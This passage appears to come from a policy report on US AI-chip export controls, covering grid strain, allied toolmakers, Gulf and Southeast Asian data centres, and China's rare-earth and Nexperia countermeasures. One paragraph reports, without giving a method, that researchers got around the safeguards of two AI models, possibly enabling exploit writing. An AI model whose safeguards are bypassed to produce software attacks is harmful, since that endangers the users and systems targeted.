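Gas generators are scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent worldwide in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power large numbers of data centres. It expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. A grid connection is still the better option for most developers, and the IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

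Despite the strain, the average American wholesale price of electricity was still largely unchanged in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. But prices can rise in areas with many data centres, and grid upgrades can raise household bills without changing the wholesale price.

American operators adapt to scarce power by giving up some speed. Nvidia offers two standard settings for Rubin, at 1,800 and 2,300 watts per chip. The higher one raises a rack's power use by 20 per cent but its performance by much less, according to Chu and colleagues. Several large cloud companies and AI developers already ran earlier chips at lower settings to get more work from each watt. Chinese operators are short of chips rather than power, so they use extra electricity to get more out of the chips they have.

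The main causes of the American electricity shortage do not depend on export controls. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. Slow grid connections and the shortage of turbines would delay the projects this money funds regardless of what Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

### Do chips kept out of China strain American grids?

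The controls could still add to American electricity demand by changing where chips go. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it can sell it elsewhere, and the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If this argument is right, the controls shift electricity use from China's grid, which has spare capacity, to an American grid that often lacks it.

If Chinese companies would have bought a tenth of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, and 72 per cent of those chips now go to the United States instead, the controls divert about 425,000 chips there. Blackwell and Rubin racks draw 1.7 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so the diverted chips would need 0.7 to 1.3 gigawatts, or 6 to 11 TWh a year at full power. The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, and growth of 2 per cent adds about 85 TWh. The diverted chips could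 therefore account for around a tenth of one year's growth in demand, which is noticeable but far from the main cause of the strain.

Even this is probably too high, because extra chips raise electricity use only at sites with spare power capacity. Where the grid connection limits a data centre's power use, the owner may replace older chips with more efficient ones or store the new ones until the connection is ready.

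The exports to China that Washington recently allowed, and that Nvidia has since halted, also involved few chips. Nvidia sold an estimated 80,000 H200s to China in the quarter to October 2026, which would draw 120 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. If Nvidia instead sold a similar number to American customers every quarter, the chips would add about half a gigawatt of demand in a year.

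Chinese companies have also kept using Nvidia chips outside China. At the end of 2025, they were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, which would need at least 0.8 gigawatts even at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 system. Much of that demand falls on grids in Southeast Asia. The controls have probably moved more electricity use to that region than they have added in the United States, at least until the November 2026 rule takes full effect.

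Under the present rules, selling more chips to China would do little to relieve American grids. The rules allow H200 exports only if they take no factory capacity away from American customers. If exporters meet that condition, those customers get as many chips as before, and their data centres use as much power.

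## How have the controls changed relations with allies and host countries?

Most allied and host governments have gone along with the American controls, but many now want protection against Washington's future decisions. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment in 2023 but still let their companies service machines in China. The Gulf states offered money and security guarantees in return for chips. Southeast Asia's data-centre boom has depended partly on Chinese customers, whom the November 2026 rule may drive away. Allied trust suffered most in June 2026, when Washington used export law to cut off foreign access to two American AI models.

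### Why equipment controls leak without allies

For many steps in chipmaking, a factory can choose between suppliers from different countries. If the US government stops Applied Materials from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory while Tokyo Electron still sells a similar one, the American company loses the order but the factory is barely affected. Lithography was a bigger problem for the US after October 2022, because no American company makes the machines that print advanced chips.

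Washington could have tried to restrict ASML's exports through the foreign direct product rule, since the company's machines contain American parts, but it chose to negotiate first. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for export controls, was little help because its members decide by consensus and include Russia. American, Dutch and Japanese officials instead reached their own agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, without naming China. The Netherlands began controlling ASML's better DUV models, its second-most-advanced machines, in September, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

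Chinese factories stocked up in the months before these rules took effect. The Dutch government then partly revoked a licence for two DUV models, the 2050i and 2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

The American rules of October 2023 also covered two older DUV machines, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. ASML therefore needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines. In September 2024 the Netherlands widened its own controls to require a licence for both models, which returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch government. Under American regulations, ASML would now apply there instead of to the American government, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

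### The dispute over servicing

Lithography machines break down over time without spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance. By April 2024 the United States was asking the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some of the machines it had sold to China, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Evertiq, an electronics news site, predicted that the affected machines would stop working in 2025 if the Dutch government agreed.

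The Netherlands chose a milder measure, requiring a licence for spare parts and software updates for restricted machines, as Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions* reports. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the result a major gap, because American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. SMIC prints Huawei's processors with DUV machines, so this maintenance probably matters more to China's current AI chip output than the sale of a few new machines.

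The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would close the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that it would ban DUV sales to all of China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also calls for allies to refuse licences for servicing at listed Chinese factories. The Dutch government called this approach undesirable and said it wanted to remain responsible for its own export policy, according to IO+, a Dutch technology site. It prefers to judge each licence separately.

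Supporters of the bill cite sales that the current rules allow. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the secretary of state in April that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn. The softer version of the act in December's defence bill would still stop some sales, so the dispute with the Netherlands is likely to continue.

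### What the suppliers stand to lose

The four main suppliers have different things at risk in China:

| Country | Main contribution | Exposure to China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography | ASML made 36 per cent of its 2024 sales there |
| Japan | Coating, cleaning and etching machines | Tokyo Electron made more than 40 per cent of its sales there in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories there |
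| Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC made about a tenth of its 2024 sales there and has a factory in Nanjing |

China accounted for close to half of ASML's sales in early 2024, when Chinese factories were still stocking up. The company says the curbs will do little harm to its results because demand elsewhere makes up for lost Chinese sales. The worldwide AI boom supports that demand, which might not make up for the losses in a slump.

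South Korea has less control over its own position. The American limits on HBM apply to Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule, so Washington did not need a Korean law. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American tools for their Chinese factories. Washington gave them open-ended permission to import these tools in 2023, but announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw that permission at the end of the year. It later decided to grant one-year approvals instead. These allow the factories to keep running, but the companies cannot rely on them when planning long-term investments.

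Taiwan gave up much of its most sensitive Chinese business earlier. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, and in June 2025 the Taiwanese government put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. TSMC has less to lose than ASML because it sells mostly to American customers.

Chinese toolmakers are a longer-term threat to all foreign suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that their share of the Chinese market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and that it was between 10 and 15 per cent before the controls tightened. China spends roughly $50 billion a year on chipmaking equipment, so ten percentage points of market share are worth about $5 billion a year to foreign companies.

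CSIS credits the controls with making Chinese factories willing to buy domestic tools, which years of state pressure had failed to do. Fear of losing foreign supplies plausibly explains such a fast change. But CSIS notes that the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older types of chip, where Chinese tools were becoming competitive anyway. The controls have therefore deprived allied companies of future customers but have not yet given China a replacement for ASML.

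### The Gulf bargain

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of the land, electricity and capital that AI data centres need, but the US government decides whether they get the chips. The Gulf states have some bargaining power because American technology companies want places to build quickly.

The largest agreement dates from May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Under it, G42, an Emirati technology group, would build a five-gigawatt campus for AI data centres, and American companies would operate much of the computing. G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, as part of a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Reuters reported at the time that the two governments were discussing 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, each year's supply would need one gigawatt, so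 the campus would be full in five years.

In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home and to bring their security rules closer to American ones. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems to reassure Washington. Saudi Arabia took a similar approach through Humain, a state-backed company that planned about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

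Licences were granted much more slowly than deals were announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Running 35,000 of these chips would take about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. American companies operating in the Gulf received separate licences. Microsoft said that month that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) in the Emirates and had permission to add the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s.

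This slow release of chips gives Washington continuing leverage, because a half-empty data-centre campus is worth little without the next licence. Critics in the United States worried that the chips would still help China, or that the best data centres would end up abroad. How well the conditions address the concern about China depends on how well American officials can check who uses the chips.

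### A boom built partly on Chinese customers

Southeast Asian countries offered land and power too, but most of their data centres grew without a similar deal between governments. The region appealed partly because it was willing to do business with both Washington and Beijing, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). American companies could build there, and Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

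Malaysia gained the most. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The country's 117 approved projects could draw up to 23.5 gigawatts, though many may never reach full size.

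The earlier controls helped create this boom by giving Chinese companies more reason to rent American chips in Johor, across the water from Singapore. Other factors, such as Singapore's shortage of land and power, would have brought some data centres to Malaysia anyway. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at between 32 and 63 per cent. Even the lower figure means that the region depends heavily on Chinese demand.

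Indonesia is a smaller host, but one deal there shows what the November rule targets. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was a Shanghai AI company. Those chips have roughly seven times the computing power at which the rule requires a licence. In Brazil, the best-known Chinese project is a large TikTok data centre in the north-east, which may partly benefit from the rule's exemption for social media.

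### How the hosts received the November rule

Investors reacted first, and shares in one Malaysian data-centre contractor, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the capacity that operators had signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialise. He explained that some operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, half of it for Chinese clients, because the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. Some of the capacity now at risk was therefore speculative from the start.

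The Malaysian government chose to comply with the American rules. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should follow them and that they would give investors clear direction. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing terms, and said Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and could not "simply accuse" anyone.

Malaysia went further a week later. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November, the Malaysian trade ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, so the blacklist took practical effect in Malaysia within days. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed alongside the United States, and Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

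Thai companies expect higher costs. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) cites an industry source who said operators would have to find out who owns each customer, who actually uses the chips and whether the customer rents them to anyone else. The source also expected American cloud companies to benefit because they are exempt from the new licence requirement. Businesses that want a reliable supply of the newest chips may switch from local providers to these American companies.

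Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips, the source added. This will be difficult for now because Huawei has delayed selling its AI systems abroad while it cannot meet demand at home. The more likely result over the next year or two is that American companies own more of the computing in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rent less of it.

Host countries also do not know how long the policy will last. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department, which will decide on the licences, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Asked about a related dispute over Megaspeed, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

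### Pax Silica and the American AI export programme

Washington has also tried to give partners incentives to stay aligned with it, mainly through Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. The first signatories, in December 2025, were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, were not among them.

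The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined the coalition in January 2026, and India joined in February. By late June it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on the opportunities of AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). *From a summit in Washington to farmland in Tarlac* (2026), a campaign newsletter from Radical Guide, reports that by October the European Union had joined and the total had reached 26.

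Funding has grown more slowly. The United States and nine partners have signed a further declaration in San Francisco, but a $250 million fund was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The fund would equal less than 1 per cent of the data-centre investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. Other projects include $50 million for a cargo-checking system in Panama and a manufacturing course with Stanford University.

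The most ambitious project is a 1,620-hectare industrial zone in the Philippines. Local opposition is strong, partly because indigenous Aeta families claim some of the land. A Radical Guide reports that officials have already told some families to leave, and that police arrested hundreds of people during protests in November. The United States and the Philippines still have to agree on how the zone will run.

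The American AI export programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is more commercial. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models and software, and federal agencies can help with finance and diplomacy. In its AI plan of the same month, the administration says it wants allies to build on American technology. The programme might make these packages easier to buy, but exporters still need any chip licences the law requires. Because the same government promotes and restricts these exports, customers have to trust that its support will outlast changes in the restrictions.

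### How this differs from CoCom

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994 and had 17 members by the end. Like Pax Silica, it was not based on a treaty. But its members kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and a member generally needed the agreement of all the others to make an exception for a sensitive item.

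Pax Silica has no such list and no shared procedure for licences. The United States writes the chip rules itself, then negotiates with the few countries whose suppliers it needs. This makes the controls faster to change than CoCom's, but partners have little say in them. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, and eleven months later the United States named it as a country with a higher risk of diversion.

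A modern version of CoCom would also require allied companies to give up much more money, because China has been one of the largest markets for ASML and Tokyo Electron, whereas the Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most Western companies. Even with less money at stake, there were serious violations of CoCom's controls. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

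### The AI models that Washington switched off

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which might have let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

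The June order was a different policy from the chip controls, but it relied on the same laws. It went further than the diffusion rule, which covered only models' parameters, by treating access to a model over the internet as an export. This contradicted the bureau's long-standing advice on cloud services. Mayer Brown also points out that one of the order's legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, while the order applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it.

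Allies were not exempt. Defense Brief's *Shifting the Narrative* notes that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share their most sensitive intelligence with the United States, also lost access. G7 leaders met in France that week, and Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron used the meeting to seek access for "trusted partners". *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman challenged Washington to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

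The US government eased the order first for organisations in the United States, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted ones on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards.

Foreign users of the two models have not needed a licence since then. But officials did not concede that the order had been unlawful when they withdrew it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the withdrawal by citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If officials judged the risks of a later model differently, they could try to impose a similar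 order.

Less formal controls also remain. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Compliance Week. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reports. Because the process is voluntary, Tech Policy Press overstates the formal position when it calls the result a de facto licensing regime, but the difference may matter little to foreign customers who have to wait for a model.

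### What Europe can build for itself

The cut-off strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and data that a country controls itself. Politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany called for more domestic capacity, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). One German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

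On 3 June, before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed Europe's biggest plan, a package that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and targets €422 billion of investment over a decade. The June order therefore cannot have caused the package, though it may help it pass. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from, and only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. One competition economist called the package "very feeble".

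The whole sum is about $490 billion, or $49 billion a year. The largest technology companies spent more than eight times that annual amount in 2025. Europe would have to spend much of its money on American chips, so a European data centre would still depend on Washington for upgrades. But the data centre would protect its users from suddenly losing a model, because nobody can remotely withdraw parameters that an operator already holds.

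Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recommend aiming for this more limited kind of independence. They think most countries cannot train leading models, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Countries can still run open-weight models on their own computers, share capacity with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access. The best open-weight models are Chinese, though, so countries that use them to reduce their dependence on the United States take on some risk that Beijing could block future releases.

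### Do the controls bind partners or teach them to hedge?

The argument that controls bind partners to the United States rests mainly on what governments have done. The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls that hurt their own companies, Malaysia told data centres to avoid firms on an American blacklist, and the Emirates matched their spending at home with spending in the United States. The EU joined Pax Silica even though the United States had cut off its access to Anthropic's models while it was preparing to join.

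The opposite case rests more on plans and predictions. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. Europe, though a US ally, built Galileo because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI for the same reason, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Neither source shows how many customers have switched because of the June order.

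Galileo also shows how long it can take to build an alternative to an American system. Europe began planning it in the 1990s and opened the first services in 2016. Such a delay would matter more in AI, because a model can fall behind in months, while a navigation system built to an old design is still useful after 20 years. Partners have therefore stayed close to Washington mostly because they lack an alternative to Nvidia's chips and the best American models, so their behavior so far is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one.

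The chip controls are also only partly to blame for the distrust. Nolan lists American tariffs and the demand for Greenland among Europe's reasons for worry, and the June order did more damage in three weeks than the equipment controls had done in three years. Equipment suppliers had time to negotiate and could keep their own licensing systems, while Anthropic's foreign customers had neither option.

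Hedging will probably begin where it is easiest. Governments can keep a copy of an open-weight model, or split their cloud contracts between suppliers, without breaking with Washington. Southeast Asian operators can also split their chip purchases once Huawei has chips to spare. Until then, the November rule gives them a strong reason to choose American customers over Chinese ones, even if they would rather keep both.

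## How has China used trade restrictions of its own?

China restricts exports of metals and rare earths that other countries need, turns away most of the advanced Nvidia chips that the United States lets it buy, and in October 2026 proposed controls on AI technology leaving the country. Only the rare-earth controls have clearly given it leverage over the United States. After China tightened them in 2025, the United States suspended one export rule and relaxed others, but kept its limits on Nvidia's best chips and on chipmaking tools. Refusing Nvidia's chips mostly hurts Chinese AI developers, and the proposed technology controls would mainly stop Chinese companies from moving their best work abroad.

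### From gallium to rare earths

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced the first of these controls in July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules on ASML's machines. From 1 August, exporters needed a licence for gallium and germanium. China produces almost all of the world's new gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, MOFCOM banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to American buyers. The timing of both measures suggests that China was retaliating for the chip controls.

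Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, MOFCOM began requiring export licences for seven of them, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world. The tariffs were the main trigger this time, rather than chip controls.

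The controls China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further than its earlier ones. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) describes six announcements covering rare earths, batteries and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Some applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule applies to foreign goods made with American technology. Chinese rare earths worth 0.1 per cent of a product's value could be enough to require a Chinese licence, so a $1 million machine containing $1,000 of them could have needed one. China's commerce ministry also planned to review case by case licence applications for rare earths meant for advanced chips or the machines that make them.

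A MOFCOM spokesman presented these measures partly as a response to the American affiliates rule of 29 September, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* gives the same sequence. MOFCOM had probably prepared the six sets of rules earlier and used the American rule as the occasion to issue them, since ten days is very little time for drafting. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the measures for a year, and it has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

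| Start | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

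China has also used export controls in disputes that were not about chips. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, after what MOFCOM (2026) called erroneous remarks about Taiwan by Japan's leader. In June it restricted exports to ten American organisations because Washington had added Chinese companies to a list of military suppliers, according to MOFCOM's press conference of 25 June.

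### Where the materials go

Gallium nitride switches large currents faster than silicon and wastes less power as heat, so engineers use it in data-centre power supplies, phone chargers and military radar. Gallium arsenide chips amplify radio signals in phones. Germanium lets infrared light through, which makes it useful for night-vision lenses and missile guidance. Manufacturers also add it to optical fibre.

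Most dysprosium and terbium goes into magnets. Small amounts of these rare earths help magnets keep their strength when they get hot, as they do in electric car motors and missile steering systems. Chip factories also need rare earths. Lithography machines use strong magnets to position each wafer to within a few nanometres, and coatings made with yttrium protect the inside of etching machines.

AI processors contain hardly any of these materials, so China cannot stop Nvidia's production directly. A long shortage could delay new chipmaking machines, spare parts and power equipment, but it would hurt car makers and arms manufacturers sooner.

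### What Washington gave up

The April 2025 licence requirements caused a shortage of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. The United States responded by restricting China's access to chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China released more magnets and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the United States also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal on magnets.

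His remark is the best evidence that China traded rare earths for chips. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for permission to sell the H20 in China, and the US government soon negotiated a share of the revenue. The software restrictions were only weeks old and may have been meant for bargaining from the start.

Washington's clearest concession was to suspend the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to gmt8press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). China paused its October controls for almost exactly the same period, so the two suspensions were very probably an exchange. Washington was under other pressures besides rare earths. China had stopped buying American soybeans, and Trump had threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff that would also have hurt American importers. The affiliates rule also burdened American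 exporters, who had to find out who owned each customer.

The link between rare earths and the H200 is weaker. Trump approved sales of the chip after the same summit, but Reuters notes that Jensen Huang had lobbied for them for months, and the US government again stood to collect part of the revenue.

Events in November 2026 suggest that this leverage has limits. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that on 9 November China extended its pause by only two months, while both governments formalised a longer truce. A week later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips anyway. MOFCOM objected, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The threat of new rare-earth controls did not prevent a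 major new chip control, and Beijing did not carry out the threat in response. It may have been unwilling to risk the wider trade talks, which in September had produced an agreement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

### How quickly other countries can replace Chinese supplies

Gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and much germanium comes from zinc smelting. Existing refineries outside China could add equipment to recover both metals within a few years, but the investment would be commercially risky. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of new gallium a year, and Chinese producers could cut their prices as soon as a competitor opened. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese ban on both metals would directly cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of its annual output.

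Traders also get around bans on metals. After China stopped exporting antimony to the United States, American antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped, which suggests that traders were sending Chinese metal through third countries, much as they do to get Nvidia chips into China.

Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium are harder to replace. Several countries have ore, but the metals are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of steps, and nearly all the plants that do this are in China. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. MP Materials, an American company backed by the Pentagon, plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Japan started looking for other suppliers after China cut its rare-earth shipments in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about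 90 per cent. China's leverage over magnets will probably last into the 2030s, though each new restriction gives governments a reason to pay for alternatives.

### How the Nexperia dispute reached car makers

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which no American rule restricted on technological grounds. But its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule of September 2025 extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

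The day after that rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents showed that American officials had told it in June that Zhang would probably have to leave his post before Nexperia could get an exemption.

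China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe, then sends many of them to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut, package and test the chips. The Dongguan plant had handled about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The ban therefore stopped chips that Nexperia had made in Germany for customers worldwide from leaving China.

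Car makers use these chips in lights, brakes and electric windows. If a car contains 500 of them at two cents each, a shortage of $10 worth of parts can delay production of a $30,000 car. Testing a replacement for safety can take months. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, although Honda, Mexico and Canada had no part in the dispute over Nexperia.

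China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after the Trump–Xi summit, and the Dutch government then suspended its order. The export ban had given Beijing strong leverage for several weeks, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. In November 2026 Nexperia was suing Wingtech and Zhang for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Amsterdam court had also ordered Wingtech not to interfere in the company, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no force in China.

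Nexperia has in practice split in two. Its Chinese arm started looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has since rebuilt its supply chain. The court-appointed officials in charge of the company are looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They deny planning to divide the company, though Wingtech says they proposed it.

### Turning away Nvidia's chips

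China began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip soon after the United States agreed to allow them again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Customs officers also stepped up checks for Nvidia chips.

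One reason for China to refuse foreign chips, despite its shortage of computing power, is that the supply is unreliable. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a company that built its data centres around such a chip could not be sure of expanding them later. Lutnick added to this worry by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Proposals in Congress to make companies track their chips also give Beijing a reason to worry about security.

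The other main reason is to create demand for Chinese chips. Local governments also encourage their use with cheap electricity. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from a German research institute, calls the policy a gamble because Chinese factories can meet only a fraction of demand. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so smaller designers such as Cambricon benefit more. The policy may matter most for software, because engineers who have to use Chinese chips will write and improve the programs that run on them.

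Beijing has been less strict about training, where Chinese chips are weakest. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries followed in August. The United States had allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

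AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to around 600,000 H100 equivalents, or about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

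That figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Either most of the chips came from earlier quarters or from sales Nvidia had not yet recorded, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

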